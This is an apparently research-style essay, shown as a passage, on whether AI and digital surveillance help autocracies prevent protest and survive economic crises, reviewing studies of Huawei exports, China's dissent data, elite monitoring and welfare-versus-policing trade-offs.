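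They conclude that autocracies learned to control the internet, but their own test of censorship gives this little support. At most levels of censorship, greater internet access was associated with about the same increase in protest. They suggest that people got around the blocks with virtual private networks, or that governments came to rely on propaganda and distraction instead. The spread of the internet may also have stopped reaching new protesters, since the people most likely to organise were probably online by 2010.

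Growth in mobile subscriptions, however, was still associated with slightly more protest in autocracies after 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments had won the contest over digital technology. Two studies that use the same protest data and ratings from the same group of experts reach different conclusions about digital repression. Frantz and colleagues find that it reduces protest directly, while Kuznetsova and Tolbert find that censorship barely changes the internet's effect on protest. Their measures differ, since Kuznetsova and Tolbert's covers only filtering, shutdowns and attacks on websites. If both studies are right, monitoring or state-run platforms may do more to prevent protest than blocking does, but neither study estimates their effects separately.

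### Who buys the technology

Governments can now import tools that they could not build. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, is one of the main suppliers. In the *Online Appendix* to their study of its sales, Carter and Carter (2024) examine digital repression after governments received Huawei technology. They used trends in countries that had not received it to estimate how digital repression in each recipient country would have developed without the transfers.

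In autocracies that received at least $1 million of Huawei technology, experts rated internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring higher by about a quarter of a point each. For filtering, that increase is an eighth of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy in 2000. Arrests for political posts rose by less. In democracies, the effects were weaker and less consistent. Growth in ordinary infrastructure, such as broadband and telephone lines, had no such effect, which suggests something about the Huawei transfers mattered.

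Two of Carter and Carter's checks are less reassuring. Monitoring, the outcome closest to AI-enabled surveillance, did not rise in autocracies when they used another common method, which compares countries before and after they received transfers. They also checked whether the experts were simply reacting to a visible Chinese presence. They conclude that other Chinese involvement had no effect, but in their results large official Chinese loans and grants were associated with more monitoring and more arrests in autocracies. These increases were about as large as those associated with Huawei transfers. Either the experts were partly reacting to China's presence, or Chinese finance and Huawei equipment tend to arrive together.

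Carter and Carter estimated the effect of Huawei technology transfers on protests to rule out the possibility that better networks had caused unrest and so provoked repression, not to find out whether protests fell. Across five thresholds for the size of the transfer, three of the estimates for autocracies were negative, two were positive, and none was distinguishable from zero. For transfers of at least $1 million, the estimate was about one fewer protest, with a margin of error from three fewer to one more. Autocracies that bought Huawei technology became more repressive online, but there is no clear sign that their citizens protested less.

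Imports of surveillance AI also follow unrest. Beraja and colleagues searched company websites and news reports and found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country became 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Imports had not risen before the unrest, and mature democracies did not react this way. The estimates are only about twice their standard errors.

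Arms imports from China rose after unrest in much the same way as imports of surveillance AI. This suggests that threatened governments strengthen all their means of coercion at once, so any later calm could come from the weapons as easily as from the cameras. Beraja and colleagues also found that electoral institutions deteriorated in countries that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but they do not claim that the imports caused this.

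Of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. If the six new democracies had been scattered at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time. The comparison is suggestive evidence about which countries become democracies, but much weaker evidence about which autocracies survive, because it leaves out regimes that fell to another dictator and includes countries that were already weak democracies.

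There has been little other cross-national research on survival since 2020. One analysis of 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 found that rulers who made more use of online disinformation were more likely to stay in power. However, it concerns leaders and propaganda rather than regimes and surveillance, and its data end before most governments had facial recognition.

### Counting protests that never happen

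All these studies judge prevention by visible events. In March 2011 Zimbabwe's government heard that the opposition was planning a march, arrested organisers and sent out riot police, and nobody marched. In August 2018 Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. Andirin and colleagues use the two episodes to show why researchers and foreign governments notice repression of open protest much more than repression that prevents it. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 crackdown and imposed sanctions after the 2018 shootings.

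Researchers cannot infer from the number of protests how many a government prevents. Suppose a country has a protest on half of all days. Its government might be blocking any protest that looks much more than 50 percent likely while its opponents try to organise one almost every day. The same frequency could arise if the government hardly ever blocked anything and its opponents organised a protest only every other day.

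Andirin and colleagues propose judging whether a government prevents protests by whether outsiders can see them coming. A government that blocks every protest it considers more than 20 percent likely will leave only protests that looked unlikely. If people announce a march a week ahead and it takes place, the government must have been willing to tolerate it. They applied this test to security alerts that the risk management firm Crisis24 sent its clients between 2010 and 2019. Their main index counts a government as preventive in any month when no alert warned of a protest in advance.

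This measure has a weakness, because a contented country with no protests also produces no warnings. Andirin and colleagues respond that the index also registered prevention in months with protests, and that it followed the start and end of emergency rule more closely than the official dates did. The index cannot distinguish prevention by software from prevention by riot police, and nobody has yet used it to test whether digital tools increase prevention.

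It has already produced evidence, however, that governments did more to prevent protest when world prices for their countries' commodity exports rose, while their use of beatings and arrests against protests under way did not change. World prices are largely outside a government's control, so this is better evidence of cause than most comparisons of rich and poor regimes. General economic growth had no such effect, which suggests that the government's own revenue matters. If the relationship also holds when prices fall, a government that depends on exports will do less to prevent protest in the years when its citizens have the most reason to join one.

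## Do monitored societies protest less when the economy fails?

Digital repression is associated with fewer protests in an average year. No cross-national study seems to have estimated the interaction between digital repression and economic crisis, which would help show whether repression prevents more protests in a crisis, when more people want to protest. Frantz and colleagues had most of the data needed to estimate it, but they included economic conditions only as a control variable.

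They did let the effect of digital repression vary over time. In later years, it reduced the chance of at least one protest slightly less than in earlier years, but reduced the number of protests slightly more. We can infer little about crises from either trend, because crises hit different countries in different years. Their machine-learning method could help, though, because it estimates a separate effect for every regime-year. A researcher who added economic growth to the model could check whether those effects are larger in recessions.

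Until someone does, the nearest evidence comes from Africa and China, and it concerns protest rather than survival.

### Mobile phones in African downturns

The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied mobile phones and protest across Africa between 1998 and 2012, while coverage was spreading. They divided the continent into small squares and compared protests in squares with and without coverage, in good and bad economic years. Phones mattered mostly in the bad years, when protests rose more in squares with coverage.

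Phone companies put up masts in towns first, and towns also have more protests. To separate the effect of phones from that of towns, Manacorda and Tesei used lightning, which damages equipment and makes a network more expensive to run. Coverage therefore spread more slowly in places with many storms, for reasons that have little to do with politics. Using these differences in coverage, they still found that phones led to more protest during downturns. Surveys suggested this was because people with phones reacted more strongly to a worsening economy and were more likely to protest when people around them did.

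This interaction effect points the other way from the resilience claim, since phones made protest more sensitive to economic trouble. But phones also let the state track their owners. Few African governments could do much tracking before 2012, so the study mostly captures the effect of people being able to talk to each other. Governments that have since added SIM card registration, location tracking and software that sorts messages are using the same networks for surveillance.

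The study also makes it harder to define "protest less." Suppose a recession causes 10 extra protests in a country without phones, 16 in a country with phones, and 12 in a country where the government monitors the phones. Surveillance has prevented four protests, but the monitored country still has two more than it would have had without phones. These invented figures support both the claim that surveillance works and the claim that technology has made crises more dangerous.

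### China's export slowdown

Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li studied the effects of the slowdown in China's export growth between 2013 and 2015. Chinese prefectures export different goods to different countries, so the slowdown hurt some far more than others. The economists predicted each prefecture's losses from its earlier exports and the change in world demand for those goods, which local politics could hardly have influenced.

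Strikes increased more in the prefectures that lost more exports. Local governments there emphasised stability more in their annual reports and shifted spending towards public security and social programmes. The central government was more likely to replace a prefecture's party secretary if the prefecture had more strikes than expected from its export losses.

China policed its population heavily before 2013, yet the economic slowdown still caused strikes. Surveillance may have reduced their number. Testing this would require comparing prefectures hit equally hard but monitored to different degrees, which Campante, Chor and Li did not set out to do. The comparison would have to use surveillance levels from before the slowdown, because the prefectures that suffered more later spent more on security.

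### Counting protests in a slowing economy

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has counted protests and other acts of dissent in China since June 2022, using news reports, civil society groups' records and Chinese social media. Officially, China has not had an economic crisis in that time, and the government reported 5 percent growth for 2025. But the property sector has been shrinking for years, and many firms cannot pay their workers or suppliers.

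According to the February issue of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), dissent rose by 44 percent in 2025, from 3,704 events to 5,343. Labour protests rose by 58 percent. Workers usually protest most in the months before the Lunar New Year, when migrants seek unpaid wages before going home. Before the 2026 holiday, there were 60 percent more labour protests than a year earlier. Even state firms fell behind on wages, and protests against three of the largest state construction companies rose by 79 percent.

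By September 2025 the total had risen year on year for six quarters in a row, according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025), but it then dropped.

| Quarter | Events | Change on a year earlier | Led by workers | Led by homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% | 38% | 29% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% | 54% | 22% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% | 24% | 36% |
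| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% | 44% | 27% |

The last row comes from a Taiwanese news report on the latest issue, 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！*. Building sites accounted for 52.8 percent of the workers' protests that quarter. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, which the news report links to local governments' dependence on land sales.

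Homeowners protest partly because developers took their money and then stalled or cut corners on their flats. But by the spring of 2026, 55 percent of homeowners' protests were about property-management companies, according to the July issue of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026). These companies often belong to the same struggling developers and charge fees that residents consider unreasonable. The issue also found that small-business owners were protesting more than ever, many over unpaid bills or rents they could no longer afford.

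Freedom House attributes much of the decline in 2026 to censorship. On 12 February the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". A preliminary analysis found that from March to June, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had half as many protest posts as in the year before the campaign.

Censorship could explain the whole drop. If it hid half of the protests in the second quarter, the 846 that Freedom House found would mean that about 1,700 took place, roughly 10 percent more than a year earlier. But fewer protests would also lead to fewer posts, so the number of posts cannot show whether censorship hid protests or fewer took place.

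The fall was also uneven. Small-business owners protested 81 times in the first half of 2026, up from 64 a year earlier. The shares in the table imply that workers' protests fell by about a fifth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while all other protests fell by nearly two-fifths. Censors may care less about wage disputes, or surveillance may have deterred other kinds of protest while unpaid workers kept protesting.

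Official statistics are a partial check, because workers can file wage claims regardless of what appears on Douyin. Local labour offices received 665,000 claims over pay in 2024, six times as many as in 2007, although slightly fewer people had jobs. If claims keep rising in 2026 while visible protests fall, that would at least show that workers still have grievances.

In June 2026, a month before Freedom House reported the first drop, Carrozza and colleagues used the rising protest count to question how well digital control works. They point out that censoring posts about unpaid wages does not get anyone paid, and that people can still organise by word of mouth. They may be right, but the economy was getting worse as the count rose, so protests might have doubled without surveillance instead of rising by 44 percent. Carrozza and colleagues partly concede this when they write that surveillance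 may be suppressing some dissent. A real fall in 2026 would show that surveillance had succeeded only if the economic pressure had stayed the same.

### Which protests surveillance deters

Most of these protests are small and have local targets. Between June and September 2022, Freedom House counted 668 events with at least 8,755 participants, or about 13 people each, according to The Washington Times (2022). Only about 7 percent had between 100 and 999 participants. The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022) reports that 64 percent of the protests in the early data targeted private companies and 33 percent targeted local governments. In at least 37 cases, the protesters won concessions, such as payment of their wages or an official investigation.

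Facial recognition frightens people who want to stay anonymous, but a worker demanding unpaid wages wants his employer to know who he is and how much he is owed. In October 2026 nine construction workers in Shantou, in Guangdong province, climbed onto the roof of a residential tower to demand their pay. They were trying to attract attention, and their employer would have learned nothing new from a camera that recognised their faces. Homeowners who gather outside the management office are in much the same position.

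China's leaders also have reasons to tolerate protests like these. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in 2013 that such protests help the central government learn which groups are unhappy and which local officials are corrupt. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave posts about local corruption online for the same purpose. The replacement of party secretaries after the export slowdown fits this account, since the central government apparently treated unexpected strikes as a sign of poor local management.

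The posts censors delete give a rough idea of what worries them more. Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared.

| Subject of the post | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| All protests | about 67% |
| Victims of injury and their families | 75% |
| Protesters being detained | 78% |
| Protests in Xinjiang | 79% |
| Protests in Beijing | 80% |
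| Petitioners with complaints to the government | 80% |
| Violence against protesters | 81% |

Most of the posts from Beijing and Xinjiang were about labour disputes, so location seems to have mattered more than the complaint. But censors still deleted most posts about ordinary protests. The government may want to know about wage disputes without letting other workers hear about them.

Dragu and Lupu argue that digital tools help autocrats mainly by keeping opposition groups from growing. If so, surveillance should deter people who try to build an organisation or link protests in different cities much more than it deters builders protesting over unpaid wages. China's treatment of owners' committees, which residents may legally form to deal with property managers, is consistent with this. The government encourages the committees in principle, but local authorities and management companies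 often obstruct them. Freedom House thinks this is because the Communist Party regards independent organisations as a potential threat.

The number of protests is a poor measure of the danger to a regime. A thousand wage disputes at separate building sites may pose little threat, while a few crowds in different cities that all blame the national leadership could be far more dangerous. If surveillance prevents the crowds but leaves the wage disputes alone, a monitored autocracy could have record numbers of protests in a downturn and be safer than it looks. A government that suppressed every small protest would lose early warnings of discontent.

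Chinese authorities have become less tolerant of protest. Freedom House found signs of repression in at least 25 percent of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13 percent in 2023, and links the rise to Xi Jinping's decision to tighten surveillance and control in neighbourhoods. The proportion rose from 39 percent to 48 percent for small-business protests. Labour protests still increased, so repression did not outweigh economic pressure, although there might have been more protests without it.

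Some local incidents grow too quickly for surveillance to prevent. Since 2024 Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases in which hundreds of people protested after harm to one person or, in one case, to animals. In Jiangyou, in Sichuan province, a video of teenagers bullying a girl spread in August 2025, and many residents thought the authorities had not done enough. Police broke up a protest of several hundred people, and thousands came out that evening. Some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing in June 2026, police detained some of those protesting against a man who had killed cats and dogs, and more residents joined the protests for the next three days.

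None of these protests began over the economy, but in both cities the police response turned a local complaint into anger at the government within hours. An economic crisis would produce many more local complaints and give police many more chances to make the same mistake.

### What the data can detect

The cross-national data on regime collapse would be too thin to settle the question even if researchers agreed on which protests matter. Frantz and colleagues' data, for example, include only 41 collapses in about 1,080 regime-years.

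Suppose 15 percent of those years were crisis years, and half of the crisis years fell in heavily monitored countries. Suppose also that a lightly monitored regime has a 7 percent chance of collapsing in a crisis year, and that heavy surveillance halves this chance, which is a high estimate of its effect.

| Crisis years only (assumed) | Low surveillance | High surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-years | 81 | 81 |
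| Yearly collapse rate | 7% | 3.5% |
| Expected collapses | 5.7 | 2.8 |

The expected difference is about three collapses over 17 years. Its standard error is also about three, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

The interaction effect is harder to detect than this gap, because researchers must subtract the difference surveillance makes in ordinary years, which is also uncertain. If surveillance makes no difference in ordinary years, the true interaction effect in this example is minus 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.7. A study would have roughly a 16 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect, even though the true effect is large. Raising that chance to the usual target of 80 percent would require almost nine times as much data. With as many autocracies as there were between 2001 and 2017, collecting that data would take about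 150 years.

Extending the data to 2025 would raise the chance only to about 21 percent. The added years would still be useful because few governments had facial recognition for most of the years before 2017.

Real data would have more problems than the example. A three-year slump counts as three crisis years, although it is one event. Expert ratings are noisy, and governments do not acquire surveillance at random.

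A null result would prove very little, because an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That range includes both surveillance that prevents every collapse in a crisis and surveillance that doubles the risk. If a study did find a significant effect, it would probably exaggerate it. With a standard error of 3.7 points, an estimate has to reach about 7 points to be significant, which is twice the true effect in the example. If journals preferred significant results, the first published study of the interaction might well report an effect at least twice the true size.

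Protest is easier to study because it is common. But under the same assumptions about crisis years, the result would be statistically significant only if surveillance reduced the effect of a crisis on the chance of protest by about 16 percentage points or more. Frantz and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of digital repression in an average year is only 4 to 6 points.

### A better test

A more promising approach would combine falls in world commodity prices with records of the surveillance technology that governments had bought before those falls. For each country, researchers would fix the share of each commodity in its exports at the start of the period. If oil made up 60 percent of exports and copper 20 percent, and their prices fell by 50 and 10 percent, the shock would be 32 percent of export earnings. They would then estimate:

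protest = b(price fall) + c(earlier purchases) + d(price fall × earlier purchases) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes worldwide changes. A negative d would mean that protest rises less after a price fall where the government already had the technology. Only contracts signed at least two or three years before the shock should count as earlier purchases, so that governments cannot have bought the technology in response to it. Researchers should leave out countries large enough to move world prices, such as Saudi Arabia.

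Most of the data exist. Beraja and colleagues have listed international deals for surveillance AI, and several projects count protests. The main weakness would be that early buyers of surveillance differ from other governments in ways that could also help them through a crisis, such as having more money or a stronger ruling party. Researchers could let the effect of a price fall vary with wealth and party strength as well as with surveillance. They could also run placebo tests. Purchases made after a price fall cannot have reduced the protests it caused, so if they appear to, something else is responsible. The same applies if ordinary network equipment appears to protect governments as much as facial recognition does.

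Price falls also shrink government revenue, and Andirin and colleagues' results suggest that governments then do less to prevent protest. The test could therefore separate commodities by who earns the money. Falls in coffee or cotton prices mostly hurt farmers, while falls in oil prices mostly reduce government revenue. If surveillance reduced protest after falls in crop prices but not after falls in oil prices, that would suggest it works only while the government can pay to run it.

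There are only about 60 autocracies, and few suffer a severe price fall in any year. Comparing regions within a country would give researchers far more observations, and China may be the best place to start. The United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and some prefectures sold far more there than others. Beraja and colleagues' contract data show how much facial recognition each prefecture's police had bought by the end of 2017. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that closed in 2025, mapped strikes throughout the period.

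Researchers could test whether the tariffs caused fewer extra strikes in prefectures where the police had already bought more of the technology. They would need to control for earlier unrest, which is one reason police buy it, and they could use facial recognition bought by hospitals and schools as a placebo. This would resemble the weather test in *AI-tocracy*, except that the shock would put people out of work. But it would cover only strikes, under a single government that was never close to falling, and cameras may deter strikes less than any other kind of protest. It would be better to measure street protests against local governments, if enough of them escaped censorship to be counted.

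## Elites, security forces and the money to pay them

Strikes and street protests rarely remove a government by themselves. Suharto and Marcos both fell after senior insiders turned on them. In an economic crisis, a ruler has to keep such insiders loyal with less money to pay them. Surveillance of the public does little to keep insiders loyal, but rulers can use many of the same tools to watch their own officials.

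### Watching the people at the top

An officer planning a coup has to find out which colleagues would join him, and each conversation risks exposing him. Suppose he needs to approach six of them and the ruler has a 2 percent chance of learning about any one conversation. He then has about an 89 percent chance of avoiding detection. If phone taps and location records raise the risk to 10 percent per conversation, his chance falls to about 53 percent.

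Software should find plotters more easily than protest organisers because it has fewer people to search. If ten of 1,000 senior insiders were plotting, software that flags 90 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about ten innocent people, few enough for investigators to check by hand. The same software would flag about half a million innocent people in a population of 50 million adults. But plotters have an advantage over protesters because they often know how the surveillance works, and some of them may run it.

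A false alarm about a general is also more dangerous to a ruler than one about a shopkeeper. Suppose a general cares only about keeping his position and thinks a coup would succeed half the time. If loyal generals keep their posts 90 percent of the time, he does better by staying loyal, and even more so if surveillance cuts the coup's chances to 30 percent. But if the ruler begins purging everyone the software flags, and loyal generals now keep their posts only a quarter of the time, he does better by plotting, even with a 30 percent chance of success. An economic crisis can have the same effect without any software, because a ruler who can no longer pay everyone has to drop somebody.

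Little research measures how rulers monitor their own elites, and the nearest cross-national evidence concerns propaganda. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) find that authoritarian leaders who spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in office. They note that insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, and argue that disinformation protects a leader by helping him justify purges, silence rivals and discourage them from organising. This could be especially useful in a crisis, when a leader wants the public to blame a minister for inflation. But a leader strong enough to purge his rivals can probably also run bigger propaganda campaigns, so the association may partly reflect strength he already had. Purges can also lengthen a leader's rule while leaving the regime with fewer capable successors.

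Regime insiders can resist being monitored. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials pushed back, and local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019. It looked for corruption rather than disloyalty, but a ruler who knows which officials steal has leverage over them, which may be one reason they objected. If a ruler needs power over his officials before he can monitor them closely, an economic crisis is a bad time to introduce such a system.

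### A smaller ruling circle

Rulers have traditionally relied on party officials and ministers for information about the country, which gives those people some bargaining power. Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, argues that AI surveillance weakens this power by giving the ruler the information directly. Across the 65 autocracies in the study, from 2000 to 2023, governments that adopted AI surveillance had smaller ruling coalitions and weaker elites. Their parties became more cohesive, and they relied more on the ruler's personal authority to justify their power.

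Martínez Pérez presents these as effects of the technology, but they could also be the habits of rulers who are concentrating power anyway and want cameras to help. Greater party cohesion is also ambiguous, because a party looks united when its members are afraid to disagree.

A smaller circle of insiders costs less, but it is unclear whether it makes a regime safer in a crisis. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and spends 80 of it on 40 insiders. If a crisis cuts his revenue to 70, he cannot pay them all. If he had already cut the circle to 20 people at the same pay, they would cost 40, and he could pay them throughout the crisis with 30 left for the police.

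If a ruler cuts his inner circle from 40 people to 20, five defectors make up a quarter of it instead of an eighth. The 20 people he dropped know how the government works and no longer gain from its survival. They are most dangerous when they can join crowds or soldiers, so a government that is good at preventing protest can probably survive with a smaller circle than other governments.

Pavlova finds that party-run regimes collapse much less often than others. Parties seem to help partly by giving many ambitious people a future in the system, so there is reason to doubt that narrowing the ruling coalition is safe. A party whose members have lost their influence may look just as disciplined but protect the regime much less. The outcomes in Martínez Pérez's study are coalition size, party cohesion and the basis of the ruler's authority, so it cannot show whether regimes that narrowed their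 coalitions survived crises better.

A ruler can also bring in new insiders. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suspects that China's AI industry may be giving Xi Jinping an alternative base of support. One of Xi's closest allies heads the commission that oversees the sector, and the state has promoted companies that fit Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks the extent of this support is not yet known.

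His broader research suggests why it might matter in a crisis. Dictators who face strong elites often repress the opposition to reassure those elites, especially when economic reforms threaten them. To compensate party insiders for market reforms, for example, Mexico's presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Lenders often demand such reforms after a crisis. A leader with his own loyal businessmen would have less need to win the established elites' consent.

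### Replacing welfare with police

Most autocrats cannot tell which citizens would rebel, because people hide their opinions. They therefore spend money on things that benefit everyone, such as pensions and clinics. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that this spending divides the opposition. It keeps moderate opponents from rebelling, and radical opponents cannot organise much without them. Jailing the radicals costs far less than buying them off, but the police must first be able to find them. Better surveillance therefore lets the ruler spend less on public services and more on catching radicals.

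Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security launched in 1998. Its first phase linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafes and stations. If someone on a watch list bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 later. Xu compared county budgets in the two groups from 1994 to 2007. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more where the system was complete, depending on the method.

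The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, a large difference given that the average county detained only 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

The table shows how county spending changed after the first phase, compared with counties that had not finished it.

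| Spending | Change (million yuan a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | +28.8 | 6.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 | 11.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 | 4.3 |
| Education | −4.3 | 11.9 |

The minus signs do not mean that these counties cut welfare. It grew more slowly there than elsewhere.

Another possible explanation is that the police took money that would have gone to welfare. Xu rejects this because the shortfalls add up to about 60 percent more than the increase in security spending. But that difference is about 16 million yuan, with a standard error of about 18 million if the four estimates are independent, so ordinary budget pressure could explain the pattern. Xu also infers which prefectures finished early from ministry awards for good police work, and forces that win awards may have been expanding anyway. Matching counties on their earlier spending trends reduces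 this problem and gives an increase of 6.9 percent, but the budget data cover only two years after 2005.

*Targeting Loyalty*, by Martínez Pérez, finds a similar pattern in 65 autocracies, comparing each country with itself over time. Where governments adopted AI surveillance, universal welfare shrank, and rulers relied more on clientelism (giving benefits in return for political support) and excluded more people from public services for political reasons. Martínez Pérez measures surveillance using Feldstein's list of governments that have acquired it.

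An economic downturn could by itself lead rulers to cut welfare and expand surveillance. Xu suggests that rulers may build surveillance because they can no longer afford to buy off everyone. If so, a study that compares welfare and surveillance year by year will exaggerate how much surveillance caused the cuts.

Governments can also punish opponents selectively without advanced technology. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed it to officials in a simple computer program. Research cited by Xu found that the earnings of people identified as Chávez's opponents then fell by 5 percent. A list like this probably frightens people more in a recession, when state jobs are harder to replace.

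Replacing welfare with policing can save a regime money, but a crisis can erase the savings by creating more radicals. Suppose services that keep a million moderates from protesting cost 100 million a year, and watching or jailing one radical costs 20,000. If there are 1,000 radicals and the police can find them, repression costs 20 million and saves the government 80 million. If a crisis turns another 4,000 moderates into radicals, repression costs 100 million and the savings disappear. The government would then need to rebuild its welfare system when it had the least money to do so.

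Welfare also cushions recessions. A worker who loses his job but keeps his medical insurance has less to be angry about than one who loses both. A regime that replaces welfare with surveillance may therefore face more discontent from the same fall in output, leaving surveillance with more protest to prevent. The interaction effect could be positive or negative, even if surveillance saves money and works well in ordinary years.

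Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on resource income. A regime close to collapse may turn to mass violence instead, as Xu acknowledges, so the theory is least informative about the deepest crises.

### Who pays for the cameras

Surveillance equipment has an advantage over welfare and police in a crisis because the government has already paid for most of it. Wages and pensions fall due every month, but cameras can run for years on a small maintenance budget. A short recession may do little damage to a surveillance system, while a long one leaves broken cameras and unpaid software licences. Chen and Zhan's study of compliance suggests that people also lose their fear of old systems. If so, when a government stops buying new systems, the existing ones may lose their effect on people before the equipment breaks down.

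Whether surveillance survives a downturn also depends on which part of the government pays for it. China's central government funded most of the Golden Shield Project, so a county short of money did not have to switch it off. The county budgets in Xu's study therefore omit most of the system's cost and cannot show whether surveillance saved the Chinese state money overall. Local police have since signed thousands of facial recognition contracts themselves, and these are more exposed to a fall in local revenue, such as the recent fall in land sales.

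Governments that import their surveillance systems are also exposed to a fall in their currency. If a supplier charges $10 million a year and the currency loses half its value, the bill doubles in local money. The supplier may offer credit to keep a friendly government in power, but it can also withdraw. Gunitsky notes that in June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced AI models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, and American companies will run the data centre that is central to its AI plans.

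The people who maintain these systems are also expensive to keep. When Russian computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. An AI system needs only a few engineers, but Gunitsky points out that a government cannot know in advance which ones it will need, so it has to retain the whole pool of specialists. In an economic crisis, these specialists can usually find work abroad more easily than policemen can.

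### People who have to obey

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats who use AI surveillance still rely on people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. A camera can identify a protester, but a police officer still has to make the arrest. In an economic crisis, that officer may be unpaid and may have family among the protesters.

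A government with good information needs fewer people to obey its orders. Suppose the police want to stop a march by detaining 200 organisers, and each arrest takes four officers half a day. Forty officers can do this in ten days, and the police chief can choose the 40 he trusts most. If the march goes ahead and 100,000 people come, he may need 5,000 officers on the same afternoon, including many he does not trust.

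Surveillance also gives officers easier orders to follow. Most policemen will phone a protester or knock on a door, but many would refuse to shoot into a crowd. Xu suggests that surveillance therefore makes dictators less dependent on soldiers, which would lower the risk of a military coup, but leaves testing this to future research. The suggestion fits Krishnarajan's argument that rulers who use the army against the public become dependent on it.

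Governments can also watch the enforcers. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that officials have some freedom to slow down or ignore orders because politicians cannot see everything they do. AI can now combine records about officials once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish the disloyal ones at scale. Zhang's finding that protests fell in Chinese cities that tracked their grid workers supports this, although those workers were probably lazy or cautious rather than disloyal.

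Monitoring works much better against one reluctant officer than against a whole unit. Officers face the same problem as protesters, because each is safer refusing an order if others refuse too. Surveillance makes refusing first more dangerous. But if unpaid wages make half the unit willing to refuse at the same time, the commander may be able to identify them all but have nobody to arrest them.

Both replies to Lian therefore hold best when threats are small. A few trusted men are enough as long as prevention works, but if it fails, the government needs a large and obedient force at short notice. That force may be smaller than before, since police departments in China hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition.

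Iran's government had AI-driven street cameras before the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Regimes have long used foreign fighters, who are more likely to obey because they have few relatives in the crowd, but these fighters must be paid or share the regime's cause. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the more radical possibility of replacing human enforcers and supporters with AI systems.

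### What rulers know

A ruler in a crisis needs to know how angry people are and whether his officials are hiding it, but his subordinates have strong reasons to mislead him. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials under-report incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also overstate its reliability. The ruler may then receive a precise risk score that looks more trustworthy than an official's report but rests on the same distorted data.

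AI can partly solve this problem by letting rulers bypass officials who hide bad news. Weber expects this to happen in China, and Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that it was possible. Local officials can hide a strike from their superiors more easily than they can alter records of phone locations, electricity use and bank payments at the same time. Payment records could show a ruler within days which towns have stopped receiving wages, but not whether the people there blame him or their employer.

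A ruler who relies on AI surveillance also depends on the engineers who maintain it. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who helped depose several emperors. The engineers decide which threats the system flags, and a ruler who does not understand their work cannot easily check it. During a rebellion, they could delay an alert by a few hours without openly disobeying anyone. Dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to capable ones, but these systems need capable engineers.

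Frightened citizens are a second source of false data. Chinese platforms turned to AI censorship because human reviewers could not read everything users wrote (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The software learns from what people dare to write, a weakness that Eddie Yang of Purdue University calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In an experiment using Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression and censorship beforehand. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought. More data did not easily fix the problem, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

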